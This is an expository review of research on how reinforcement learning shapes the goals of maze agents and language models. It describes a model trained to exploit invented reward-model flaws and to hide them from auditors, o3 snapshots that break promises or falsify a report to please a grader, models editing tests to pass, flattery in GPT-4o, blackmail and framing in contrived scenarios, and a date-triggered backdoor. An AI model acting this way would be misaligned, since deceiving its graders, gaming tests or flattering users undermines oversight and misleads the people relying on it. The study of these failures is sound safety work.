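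In the real saliency matrix, training on one feature can also change the value of another, which Brown and Young call *feature confusion*. In the fitted matrix, training on diamonds raises the value of circles, perhaps because the two look alike at 16 by 16 pixels, while training on crosses lowers the value of rings. Something similar might explain one of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's stranger agents, which had trained only on red lines but competently pursued a blue line when the alternative was a green one.

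The method used 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents and correctly predicted which object an agent would prefer in 88 per cent of clear cases. Excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object lowered this to 79 per cent. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also made useful predictions about agents with two. The predictions became much worse when the first stage was ignored, but only slightly worse when the order of the stages was. Order had a real effect, but it explained little of the variation among agents.

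### The whole and the sum of its parts

All of these predictions assume that goals are additive. However the saliency matrix mixes features during learning, an object's final value is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. The test from the red cross example can check that assumption, with rings in place of balls:

Interaction = V(red cross) − V(red ring) − V(blue cross) + V(blue ring)

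An additive composite gives 0. For example, if an agent starts with all values at 0 and trains on red crosses, the formulas with the fitted matrix give values of 1.43, 0.35, 0.90 and −0.18 for these objects, and 1.43 − 0.35 − 0.90 − 0.18 = 0. Latent policy gradients would give 0 even for an agent that wanted only red crosses, so the method can only fit such an agent badly and cannot detect that its goal is interactive.

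Psychologists have long studied the same question in animals. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, which helped to inspire Brown and Young, the strength of a combination of signals is the sum of the strengths of its parts, as *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* explains. Rival "configural" theories treat the combination as a new signal. One test is to train an animal on two signals separately and then present both together. If the animal adds their strengths, it should respond more strongly to the pair than to either alone. According to *SSCC TD*, many experiments have found this effect and some have not.

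In a harder test, called *negative patterning*, the animal must learn that signals A and B each predict an outcome alone but not together. This is an exclusive-or, so adding separate values for A and B cannot solve it. *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks* points out that treating each signal separately can explain blocking but not negative patterning.

Durrieu, Wystrach and colleagues (2020), in *Fruit flies can learn non-elemental olfactory discriminations*, gave flies an electric shock with each of two odours but not with a mixture of them. After one round of training, the flies avoided the safe mixture more than the single odours, as if they were adding up two dangers. After five rounds, they preferred the mixture to the single odours. They still avoided it when the alternative was an unfamiliar odour, though less than before, so their behaviour had shifted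 only partly from additive to interactive.

The flies had to learn an interaction between features to avoid shocks. No stage of Brown and Young's training required this, because each stage had at most one goal and one distractor, which always differed in colour or shape. If their agents learned interactions anyway, that would be evidence that training can produce them even when the task doesn't require them.

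### Interactions that depend on the scale

The result of this test also depends on how researchers measure value. Suppose an agent values a red cross at 2, a red ring at −1, a blue cross at −1 and a blue ring at −4. The interaction is 2 + 1 + 1 − 4 = 0, so the goal is additive. When each object is presented alone, the agent goes to it about 88, 27, 27 and 2 per cent of the time, respectively. Applying the same test to these percentages gives 88 − 27 − 27 + 2 = 36 points, which looks like a large interaction. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* describes the same problem in human judgments, where effects that are additive on an underlying scale can seem to interact in the probabilities.

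Geneticists have shown how often this happens in practice. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* (Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) examined 188 statistically significant interactions between people's sex and their genetic scores for various traits. Taking the logarithm of the trait removed 23 per cent of them, and choosing the best from a family of similar transformations removed 46 per cent. A highly significant interaction for height disappeared on the logarithmic scale.

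Some interactions, such as exclusive-or, remain under any rescaling that preserves the order of the values. If an agent prefers red crosses to blue crosses but blue rings to red rings, its colour preference reverses with shape, which no additive goal can produce. The goal of an agent that wants only red crosses is also non-additive on every scale, but only if the agent is exactly indifferent among the other three objects, which is hard to establish. A reversal is therefore the most convincing sign of an interactive composite.

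### How additive were the agents?

Brown and Young did not report this test for individual agents, but they did report how well different descriptions fitted the agents' choices. Their measure, called the loss, is 0 for a perfect match:

| Description | Loss |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.3679 |
| Latent policy gradients without feature confusion | 0.1765 |
| Latent policy gradients with interactions but without feature confusion | 0.1605 |
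| Latent policy gradients | 0.1513 |
| A separate value for each feature, fitted to each agent | 0.1247 |
| A separate value for each object, fitted to each agent | 0.0921 |

The last two rows give the lowest losses that any description of their kind could achieve. The first of these assumes that every agent values an object by adding a value for its colour to a value for its shape. The second lets each agent assign any value to each of the 24 objects. Compared with random guessing, the second reduces the loss by 0.2758 and the first by 0.2432, or 88 per cent as much. So an additive composite of colour and shape describes the average agent well.

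Interactions between features could account for the remaining gap of 0.0326. Object values can fit more of the chance variation in the data, but with 27,600 test episodes per agent, this should contribute only about 0.0003 to the gap. The agents' goals were therefore not perfectly additive, at least on this scale.

We can't tell from the gap what the interactions were. Some may be trivial. For example, black objects are the same colour as the walls, so their shapes may be harder to make out, which would make shape matter less for black objects than for red ones. Because the gap is an average over 298 agents, it could also come from many agents with a slight interaction that another scale would remove, or from a few with strange and highly interactive goals. Even giving each object its own value left a loss of 0.0921, almost three times the gap, so the lack of any fixed scores that fit the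 agents was a larger source of error than interactions between features.

Adding interactions to the version without feature confusion lowers the loss from 0.1765 to 0.1605, and it also helps on agents held out of the fitting. The version with interactions fits worse than the standard one in the middle rows of the table, but that comparison is less fair because Brown and Young also removed feature confusion from the version with interactions, to limit the number of parameters.

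Even this comparison is not decisive. When Brown and Young excluded episodes in which agents reached neither object, the order reversed and the version without interactions had the lower loss (0.0823 against 0.0856), although the version with interactions still predicted the preferred object correctly slightly more often. Interactions may help mainly to predict whether an agent goes for either object at all. The version with interactions also has 67 fitted parameters, compared with 12 for the version without. Its interaction terms change only when their two features appear together in a training object, so it could explain an extra preference for red crosses after training on red crosses, but not an unexpected preference for black rings.

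### One seed for each training history

Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed. They argue that the many similar pipelines partly make up for this, which is reasonable for averages such as the effect of shape but not for rare agents. If one seed in 500 produces a strange goal, the chance that 298 agents include even one such agent is only about 45 per cent. If one did appear, nobody could tell whether its goal came from the seed or the training history.

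The random seed can matter a great deal even when training looks normal. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports that agents' test success in an 8 by 8 gridworld ranged from about 26 to 67 per cent depending on the seed, despite similar performance in training. In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), language models that were equally accurate on familiar data generalised differently, and with some seeds the model kept switching between competing rules during training. Researchers who test an agent only once, at the end of training, could therefore mistake temporary behaviour for a settled goal.

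Brown and Young also used only one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze. Their objects combine two features that vary independently, which makes them easy to analyse but rules out interactions among three or more features. The real world rarely divides so neatly into colours and shapes. Brown and Young acknowledge that values may not be additive when goals have a more complicated structure.

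### An experiment that would settle it

Brown and Young have released their data, which may already contain part of the answer. The 24 objects allow 90 different four-object comparisons per agent, so researchers could calculate the interactions directly and see whether they are small and widespread or large and confined to a few agents.

To find out how often training produces an interactive composite that the reward doesn't require, researchers would need both the many test pairs of one study and the many seeds of the other. They could train 500 agents to seek red crosses, changing only the random seed. If training ran as fast as in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes, this would take about 333 hours on one graphics processor. They would reward a second group for red crosses and blue rings but not for red rings or blue crosses, a task that requires an interaction between color and shape. If the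 test missed the interaction in agents that had learned this task, it would be too weak to support conclusions about the first group.

Each agent would then face every pair of objects, and each object alone, at several points late in training. The researchers would use half of the test episodes to look for reversals, such as preferring red crosses to blue ones but blue rings to red ones, and the other half to confirm them. The confirmation is needed because a search through 90 comparisons in each of 500 agents would turn up many reversals by chance. They would also need to check that the network's internal activity distinguishes the objects, and leave out black objects, to avoid mistaking difficulty perceiving objects for an odd preference.

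If none of the 500 agents had a confirmed reversal, the true rate of reversals would probably be below about 0.6 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. This limit would apply only to objects with two features and a goal that always looks the same. The next step would be to add features such as size and stripes and make each one an imperfect guide to the reward, since imperfect cues led to blends in both the classifiers and the cheese-seeking mouse.

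If the same reversals appeared in many agents trained from different seeds, they would probably come from how the network represents the objects, and researchers could learn to predict them. If the reversals differed from seed to seed, an agent's goal would be unpredictable in the way that Yudkowsky and Soares expect, even to someone who knew its whole training history apart from the seed.

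## Controlled experiments on language models

Brown and Young's maze agents had to learn what a cross was from their own training. A language model begins reinforcement learning with concepts it has already learned from text, and one of them may cover many of the behaviours its trainers reward. If a model is rewarded for a long list of odd behaviours, it could learn them one by one, which would make its objective a composite. It could also learn to act on a single concept that implies the whole list. Both would earn the same reward, but they can be told apart by testing a behaviour that falls under the concept and has never been rewarded.

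### Fifty-two invented flaws

Researchers at Anthropic ran such a test in 2025, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al.). They invented 52 flaws that reward models might have. These fictional reward models gave higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate, even when it didn't suit the dish, and to Python code whose variable names broke the language's usual style. They gave lower scores to answers that advised people to see a doctor.

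Most of these behaviours raise the score only in their own context. Chocolate, for example, improves the score of a recipe but not of a poem. A model that valued all 52 behaviours for their own sake would therefore value a very bizarre interactive composite.

The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku in three stages:

1. The model read 522,670 synthetic documents, such as memos and paper abstracts, set in a world where an Oxford study had discovered the flaws. The fictional background stressed that users did not share these preferences.
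2. The researchers told a copy of the model to maximise its reward-model score and to plan each answer in a hidden scratchpad. They then removed the instruction and the planning, discarded every conversation in which any of five held-out flaws could have come up, and trained the model on the remaining 74,177 answers.
3. In 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the model earned a reward for exploiting any of the other 47 flaws and a large penalty for talking about them.

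After each stage, the researchers measured how often the model showed each behaviour when it had the opportunity:

| Stage | 47 trained flaws | 5 held-out flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After the example answers | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The model's rate on the held-out flaws rose by 25 points after the documents, compared with 16 points for the flaws it had practised. If it had learned only the list, its rate on the held-out flaws would have stayed near 20 per cent. The larger rise doesn't mean that the model preferred the held-out flaws, because there were only five of them and they may have been easier to exploit. But two other choices of held-out flaws gave similar results.

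Here the composite is the training reward and the proxy is "do whatever reward models score highly", which reverses the usual roles. The reward favoured 47 behaviours and was neutral on the other five, so a model that had learned the list of 47 would have learned its reward faithfully. The proxy agrees with the reward on those 47 but also favours the other five.

### What the documents supplied

The model could extend the list of behaviours only because it had already been trained on documents that contained the rest of the list. One held-out behaviour was to include a colour word in answers written in Spanish, which nobody could infer from behaviours involving chocolate and variable names. When Marks and colleagues left out the documents but kept the later training stages, the model showed the behaviours much less often.

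The documents might also have had an effect simply by making the model more likely to produce chocolate and colour words. To limit this, the researchers put a tag before each document so that the model would be less likely to reproduce the material elsewhere. When they trained without the tag, the behaviours became more common even before any training to exploit the flaws.

To address this problem, another test had the model read several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered flaw in reward models, such as a preference for code blocks, and then answer a question about a different article. The researchers measured how often the model adopted the new behaviour and compared this with how often it did so when the article attributed the same preference to others, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers. The difference was close to zero before the model was trained on example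 answers, and it grew during later training. The model had become responsive to the preferences of reward models in particular, including preferences it had only just read about.

Carlsmith's estimate that pointing to a concept takes 50 bits helps explain why training might favour this solution. At 50 bits each, a list of 47 behaviours takes 2,350 bits, while "whatever reward models like" takes only 50. But the shorter description works only if the network has already stored what reward models like, which this one had learned from the documents. Without them, the model could not infer from the concept that it should put chocolate in a recipe, and it would have to learn the list.

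The experiment shows that a model can learn a unifying concept during training when one is available. It provides little evidence about what a model learns from dozens of rewarded behaviours that have nothing in common.

### How the model looked to outsiders

Marks and colleagues also asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them how it had been made. Three teams had access to its parameters and training data, and all three found the invented documents, in 1.5 to 31 researcher-hours. The fourth team could only talk to the model. After more than 70 researcher-hours, it had identified fewer than 15 per cent of the behaviours and had not found the correct explanation.

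The fourth team saw the model as a collection of quirks. It might give an element's atomic number for no apparent reason, or finish a poem with extra rhymes about writing it. The team could not rule out that someone had trained each quirk directly. Anyone who finds a strange assortment of behaviours in a model faces the same difficulty, because there may be a short explanation that depends on something they have never read. A list of quirks is therefore weak evidence of a composite objective, even if every quirk is real.

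The network's internal activity is some evidence that it learned a single concept. The researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's activity into simpler features, here about a million. One feature was active on text about the invented flaws. It was also the 18th most active feature on an answer about wedding rings that included gold's atomic number, and the 51st on a poem with extra rhymes, one of the held-out behaviours. It is hard to see why a list of separate habits would activate the same feature in both cases.

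The feature's effect is less clear. When the researchers strengthened features of this type, some of the behaviours became less likely, and they did not understand why. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) have since released an open replication of the model, so other groups can look for the concept and the list inside it.

### Opposite beliefs about the grader

Marks and colleagues deliberately created a model that tries to please reward models. Højmark and colleagues looked for a similar tendency in snapshots of o3, where nobody had intentionally introduced one. Besides the broken-promise test, they studied three coding style choices, such as whether the model puts text in single or double quotation marks. There is no moral reason to prefer either kind of mark, and the code works equally well with both.

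In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained each snapshot on documents that treated the grader's preference as an established fact, because a capable model that is simply told what its grader likes may recognise the statement as a test. They explain that instilling a single belief is not enough, because a model that learns that the grader likes double quotation marks may infer that users like them too, and use them to please users. In an early trial with a different style choice, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required one style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted that style.

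The solution was to make the grader disagree with someone. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers double quotation marks and users prefer single ones, while another copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

Grader gap = (rate of double marks when the grader prefers them) − (rate of double marks when users prefer them)

A model that always sides with the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always sides with users has a gap of −100. A model that uses double marks regardless of who wants them has a gap of zero.

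Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each of four o3 snapshots, covering three style choices and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. They reported the gaps between these authorities in log-odds, which don't compress differences near 0 or 100 per cent. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during o3's reinforcement learning, while the gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

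A fixed list of coding habits would not produce this pattern. The two copies began with identical habits, and their documents discussed the same quotation marks but gave opposite accounts of who preferred which. Imitation is also unlikely to explain it, since the documents described preferences without showing models acting on them.

The broken-promise test gives the clearest numbers. The promise was not to use a file-editing tool that the model needed for its task, and the documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership on whether finishing matters more than honesty:

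| Snapshot | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late snapshot was already breaking promises at a rate of about 87 per cent before it read any of the documents, so they did not teach it to do so. The belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour. Both sets of documents made the early snapshot break fewer promises, perhaps because both discussed honesty at length. Comparing the two sets is therefore more informative than comparing either with the original model.

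The late snapshot also showed a much larger gap than the early one in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a regulatory report.

### From one trick to a general aim

Rewarding a narrow kind of cheating can strengthen a model's tendency to side with the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models on coding problems checked by automatic tests, and both learned to edit the tests. Højmark and colleagues then measured how the models chose between two ways of building a list in Python. The average gap in the grader's favour had risen from 33 to 86 points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

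Editing tests could have remained an isolated habit, and Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped and never thinks about its grader. The gpt-oss model instead became more responsive to the grader on a question of style unrelated to editing tests. This looks like a simple concept with strange consequences. When asked for a random odd number, one late o3 snapshot returned 4 because a stray block of text mentioned a grader that rewards even numbers.

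But the concept may not apply everywhere. Højmark and colleagues suggest that in ordinary conversation a model could rely on what satisfies users, and think about graders only in tasks that resemble its training. Its objective would then be an interactive composite, although an understandable one. The trend in o3 was strong on short Python problems and the promise task but mixed on two of the other main tests. This difference might reflect dependence on context, or the models may have recalled the documents less often in those two tests.

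More than one simple concept could also explain the results. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that an AI might want each of its actions to be reinforced, or might want developers to deploy it, whatever reward it gets. Like reward-seeking, these goals are plausible because they are simple and fit a wide range of training. A model that wanted to be deployed would also use the quotation marks its grader liked if it believed good grades lead to deployment.

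None of this explains which part of o3's training made the tendency stronger. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for studying such questions by measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning.

### Can a model have both the list and the concept?

The experiments so far treat the list and the concept as alternatives, but a model could easily learn both. Marks and colleagues directly rewarded their model for exploiting the 47 flaws, so it may have acquired a habit of adding chocolate as well as a wish to please reward models. Its success on held-out flaws shows that it learned more than the list, but doesn't rule out that it learned the list too.

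To find out why the model adds chocolate, researchers could adapt psychologists' devaluation test by giving the model new documents in which reward models have been repaired and no longer score chocolate highly. The model should stop adding chocolate if it did so only to get high scores, but continue if it had formed a habit.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training raised the share of recipes containing chocolate from 20 to 60 per cent, and the new documents then lowered it to 30 per cent. If the model fully believed the documents, the concept would account for 30 of the 40 percentage points that training added, and the habit for the other 10. A model with many such leftover habits would have a composite objective, even though a single concept had produced most of it.

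The late o3 snapshot comes close to passing this test for one behaviour, breaking promises. It stopped breaking most of its promises once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so little of its promise-breaking can have been a fixed habit. Højmark and colleagues have released their documents, which should make it easier to test for other tendencies.

### No effect in Olmo 3

The result has not replicated on the only open model where someone has publicly tried to repeat it. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning. That training used *verifiable rewards*, which a program can assign by checking an answer. vigji did the project during a course in AI safety research and reported the failed replication in December 2026.

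One explanation is that Olmo 3 really isn't a reward-seeker. The o3 snapshots came from a run that trained only for capabilities, with no safety training, and OpenAI probably used far more computing power for it. Before reinforcement learning, Olmo 3 had also been trained on example answers and on preferences between pairs of answers. Højmark and colleagues studied only one reinforcement learning run, so they could not show that such runs generally produce reward-seeking.

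The method may also have missed a tendency that was there. Højmark and colleagues revised their documents and training recipe many times before they got reliable results, and they warn that a poor set-up could produce a null result on a new model. vigji's project used adapters (small sets of added parameters), whereas Højmark and colleagues retrained the whole of o3. But this difference alone can't explain the result, because Højmark and colleagues also found large gaps when they used adapters on gpt-oss-120b.

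*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* compares two versions of Olmo that differ only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. The later version was roughly twice as likely to write that it might be in a test. This doesn't contradict vigji, because a model can notice that it is in a test without caring what the grader wants.

The null result for the ordinary Olmo 3 model would be much more convincing if a version trained to please its grader showed a large gap under vigji's set-up. Højmark and colleagues ran this kind of positive control. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and checked that their method could tell them apart. It generally could, although on three of four tests the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader.

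Even then, the absence of reward-seeking would not imply that Olmo 3 values a bizarre composite. It might do what users want, or have a set of sensible habits. The replication rules out only one simple explanation of the model's behaviour.

### When narrow training has broad effects

In the experiments on graders, the unifying concept concerned the training process. Other studies have found that training on a narrow subject can broadly change a model's behaviour in ways that have no obvious connection to that subject. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and co-authors fine-tuned models on small sets of harmless-looking data. A model that learned outdated names for birds began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century.

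Another model learned many innocent biographical details that fit Adolf Hitler but didn't individually identify him, and it took on his persona. Here too, the model could have learned a list of unrelated facts, such as favourite music, but it inferred the concept that connects them, in this case a person. The model already knew about Hitler from pretraining, so no documents had to supply the concept this time.

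The "inductive backdoors" of the title are closer to interactive composites. A model learned the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the later films, but turned malevolent when told that the year was 1984, the year of the first film, in which the character is a villain. Someone who knows the plots could easily explain this objective, but it would seem bizarre to anyone else, because a seemingly arbitrary date reverses the model's goals.

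These cases show that a compact idea can have strange consequences. They are less direct evidence about reward proxies, because the models learned from examples rather than from a score.

Reward can have similar effects. Anthropic found in 2025 that models that learned to cheat in reinforcement learning could become misaligned in other ways. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, followed this up with a different training set-up and also found some misalignment, but a reader pointed out that the rates were low on every test except one, in which the model could frame a colleague. Learning to cheat therefore does not always lead to broader misalignment, at least not to the same extent.

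### Rewarding good behaviour

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, asked whether good behaviour spreads as well. The OpenAI team chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and generated difficult conversations in 12 fields such as health, law and education. For example, the model might have to correct an unsupported medical claim while still being useful. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good answer.

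The team then trained two models with the same amount of computing power, one on ordinary reinforcement learning data and the other with 5 per cent of that data replaced by these conversations. The second model did better on 44 of 53 tests that other researchers had built independently, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It did statistically significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on three.

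A stricter experiment limited the added conversations to health. The resulting model still did better than the ordinary one on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On impossible coding tasks, where a higher score means less cheating, it scored 0.400 and the ordinary model scored 0.136. Learning a list of rules about medical advice would not obviously stop a model from cheating at programming.

This is the counterpart of the narrow training that made models worse, and the same explanation fits both. Training may select a character the model knows from text, such as a conscientious adviser, and that character then determines how the model behaves elsewhere. If so, the outcome is far from bizarre. The team rewarded a small sample of good behaviour and got more of the same kind in situations they had not trained on.

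Training does not seem to raise or lower good behaviour as a single quantity. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the scores of many OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on a large set of alignment tests. The average correlation between two tests was only 0.107, though chance would give about zero. The single dimension that best summarised the scores accounted for 28 per cent of the variation, compared with 15 to 21 per cent expected by chance. A model can therefore improve in one respect without improving in another, and its overall character may still be mixed.

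Reward-seeking could also explain the improvement. In the added conversations, the grader rewarded honesty and caution. A model that had learned to do what graders reward would also score well on later tests if it guessed that those graders rewarded the same things.

The two explanations predict different responses to the contrastive documents. After learning that its grader prefers confident guesses and that users want accuracy, a model that had acquired a good character should go on giving careful medical advice, while a reward-seeker should start guessing. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that their model resisted harmful prompts better than the ordinary model and kept more of its good behaviour after training on unsafe medical answers. This is some evidence of a more settled character, though they say further work is needed to establish where the resistance comes from.

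### Characters and leftovers

A character in this sense is a composite. A conscientious adviser values accuracy, kindness and the user's independence, and the importance of each depends on the situation. Describing all of that from scratch would take a lot of information, but a model trained on text about many such people needs only enough information to pick out that kind of character. Training can therefore produce a complicated objective with as little information as a simple one would need. Because the complexity comes from human writing, people will usually recognise the result, though they may not be able to predict which character a given dataset will select.

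A truly arbitrary composite would have parts that no character or concept connects. Engels and Nanda (2026) describe a possible source of such composites in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* They studied a version of Google's Gemini that had learned only from example answers, many written by another model, its "teacher". This version's oddities included confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived scenario. For some small sets of prompts, both traits disappeared when a different teacher wrote the answers but remained when the researchers deleted the prompts.

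Date confusion and blackmail have no obvious connection except that both appear in the teacher, and the student seems to have inherited them together. They may still have a common cause, since one hypothesis Engels and Nanda discuss is that the examples select a particular kind of assistant. Another is that a model can pick up arbitrary traits from data written by a model with the same starting parameters, even when the data are unrelated to those traits.

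The same route may have affected the model with the 52 flaws. A copy of the model that was trying to maximise its reward-model score wrote the example answers. Removing every conversation that touched on a held-out flaw might not have removed all trace of that aim. But the effect was much weaker without the documents, which suggests that the model's knowledge of the flaws mattered more.

These inherited traits are not yet proxies for a reward, because no reward selected them. They could become part of one if later reinforcement learning happened to strengthen them or did not select against them. The combination would look arbitrary to someone who saw only the final stage of training, like the maze agent's leftover preference for blue diamonds.

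## Quirks traced in released language models

Marks and colleagues chose their model's quirks in advance, but publicly released models sometimes develop quirks that nobody intended, and occasionally the company finds out why. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how several generations of the company's models came to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures so often in their metaphors.

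### From one personality to the rest of ChatGPT

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked OpenAI to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, but OpenAI did not find this especially alarming. By March 2026, when GPT-5.4 came out, some users were complaining that goblins appeared in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*.

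A second investigation found that most mentions of goblins came from "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT, which was instructed to be playful and to enjoy the world's strangeness. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, so it mentioned them about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT did.

OpenAI then compared answers produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks with neither word. One reward signal, designed to encourage the Nerdy style, tended to score the answers with those words higher, doing so in 76.2 per cent of the datasets.

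This explained the goblins in Nerdy responses but not those in other responses, because OpenAI had applied that reward only under the Nerdy instructions. During training, mentions without those instructions had risen by nearly the same proportion as mentions with them. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward made goblins more common in the model's answers, some of those answers became examples for supervised fine-tuning, and training on the examples made goblins more common still.

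OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and GPT-5.4's use of the words dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had, and its fine-tuning data contained many examples with those words.

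As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. In May, TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026) still reported lines such as "The spreadsheet goblin is still a goblin" from a conversation about a presentation.

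### A flawed reward and a missing condition

OpenAI wanted a playful style, but the reward also favoured creature words. A model that mentioned goblins under the Nerdy instructions had therefore learned its training reward faithfully. The mistake was in the reward, and OpenAI does not explain why it favoured these words.

The creature words spread to other conversations through generalisation. The reward was an interactive composite, since these words earned extra only under the Nerdy instructions. The model learned a habit that depended less on those instructions, like the agents that kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that training penalised mentions of goblins elsewhere, so the model had little reason to limit them to the Nerdy instructions.

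The 78-fold difference does not by itself show that the model learned it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 per cent of Nerdy answers and 0.0125 per cent of other answers mentioned goblins at first, and that training then multiplied both figures by ten. Nerdy answers would gain 9 percentage points and other answers only about 0.11, which looks like a strong interaction. On a logarithmic scale, however, both would rise by the same amount and the interaction would be zero. The Nerdy instructions ask for prose in which goblins are likely anyway, and training seems to have made them more likely everywhere.

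GPT-5.5 is weaker evidence about the effects of reward because it may have picked up much of the habit by imitating earlier models' answers. The version of Gemini that Engels and Nanda studied seems to have picked up oddities from its teacher model in a similar way.

### Does the model value goblins?

An agent that values something will go out of its way for it, but OpenAI's account doesn't describe a model doing this to mention a goblin.

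*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports informal tests with ten replies to each question. Asked for its favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.5 answered "garden" nine times and never "goblin". It called goblins bad in all ten replies, but good in all ten when given the Codex instructions, which tell it not to mention them. An opinion that reverses so easily is poor evidence of a stable value. The post took the lack of goblins as evidence that they did not come from training on human feedback, but its questions could easily have missed the habit. The model had learned to use goblins as a metaphor when explaining other things, which is different from liking them as a subject.

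*Do LLMs Have Desires?* comes closer to the detour test. Seven models entered fictional writing competitions in which a sponsor would fund some outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas, if the model's entry won. No model reliably wrote better for outcomes it had consistently said it preferred. The models did write better when told to try hard, and worse overall when the prize was harmful, such as research on bioweapons. So a model can have consistent stated preferences that do not motivate its work.

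On present evidence, mentioning goblins is better described as a habit than as something the model values. If a model left a useful fact out of a short answer to make room for a goblin, that would not show that it values goblins, because a habit can also make an answer worse. For a better detour test, researchers could let the model choose between two assignments before it writes anything. One would be dull, and the other would be playful but less useful to the user. In some trials, the playful assignment would forbid creatures. A model that valued mentioning goblins should choose the playful assignment more often when creatures are allowed, while a habit that begins only once the model is writing playful prose should not affect the choice.

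### One idea or a list of animals?

OpenAI identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tic words, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Most of these creatures are small nuisances, so the composite may be less arbitrary than it looks. A commenter on *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes the goblins as sprites that cause mischief the way software bugs do. Programmers have long used such images. Another commenter quotes an early Unix manual in which a gnome gathers the characters the user types.

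If the network has one feature for mischievous creatures, the quirk is a simple correlate of the Nerdy reward, and only its frequency is bizarre. As with the 52 invented flaws, held-out cases would help to test whether it has such a feature. If it does, mentions of imps and weasels should have become more common too, even if they never appeared in a rewarded answer, while mentions of swans should not.

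### Flattery from several small changes

A year earlier, OpenAI had traced a more harmful quirk. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

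Changes to a reward that are each harmless alone can be harmful together, even if their effects on the reward simply add up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the original reward scores a candid answer 5 points above a flattering one, and that each of three changes shifts the balance 2 points towards flattery. The candid answer still leads by 3 points after one change and by 1 point after two. After all three, the flattering answer leads by 1 point, and training switches from strengthening candour to strengthening flattery.

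OpenAI describes its reward as a set of signals with relative weights, so the reward was a composite, probably an additive one. The model seems to have learned something simpler, which was to agree with people. Flattering them, endorsing their doubts and encouraging their anger are all forms of agreement, and agreement is a familiar correlate of a thumbs-up rather than a bizarre one.

This explanation is incomplete, because the changes to memory and data were not reward signals. OpenAI found that memory made flattery worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. It called its diagnosis an early assessment, and could test it by training one model for each of the eight combinations of three changes to see whether their effects on flattery add together.

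### Strange drives or shallow habits?

*The goblins are the paperclips* calls the goblins the cleanest evidence so far for the mechanics behind Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything it can into them. A narrow reward favoured a superficial feature, and the behaviour spread to situations where nobody had rewarded it. The essay stresses that this required no planning or strategic thought.

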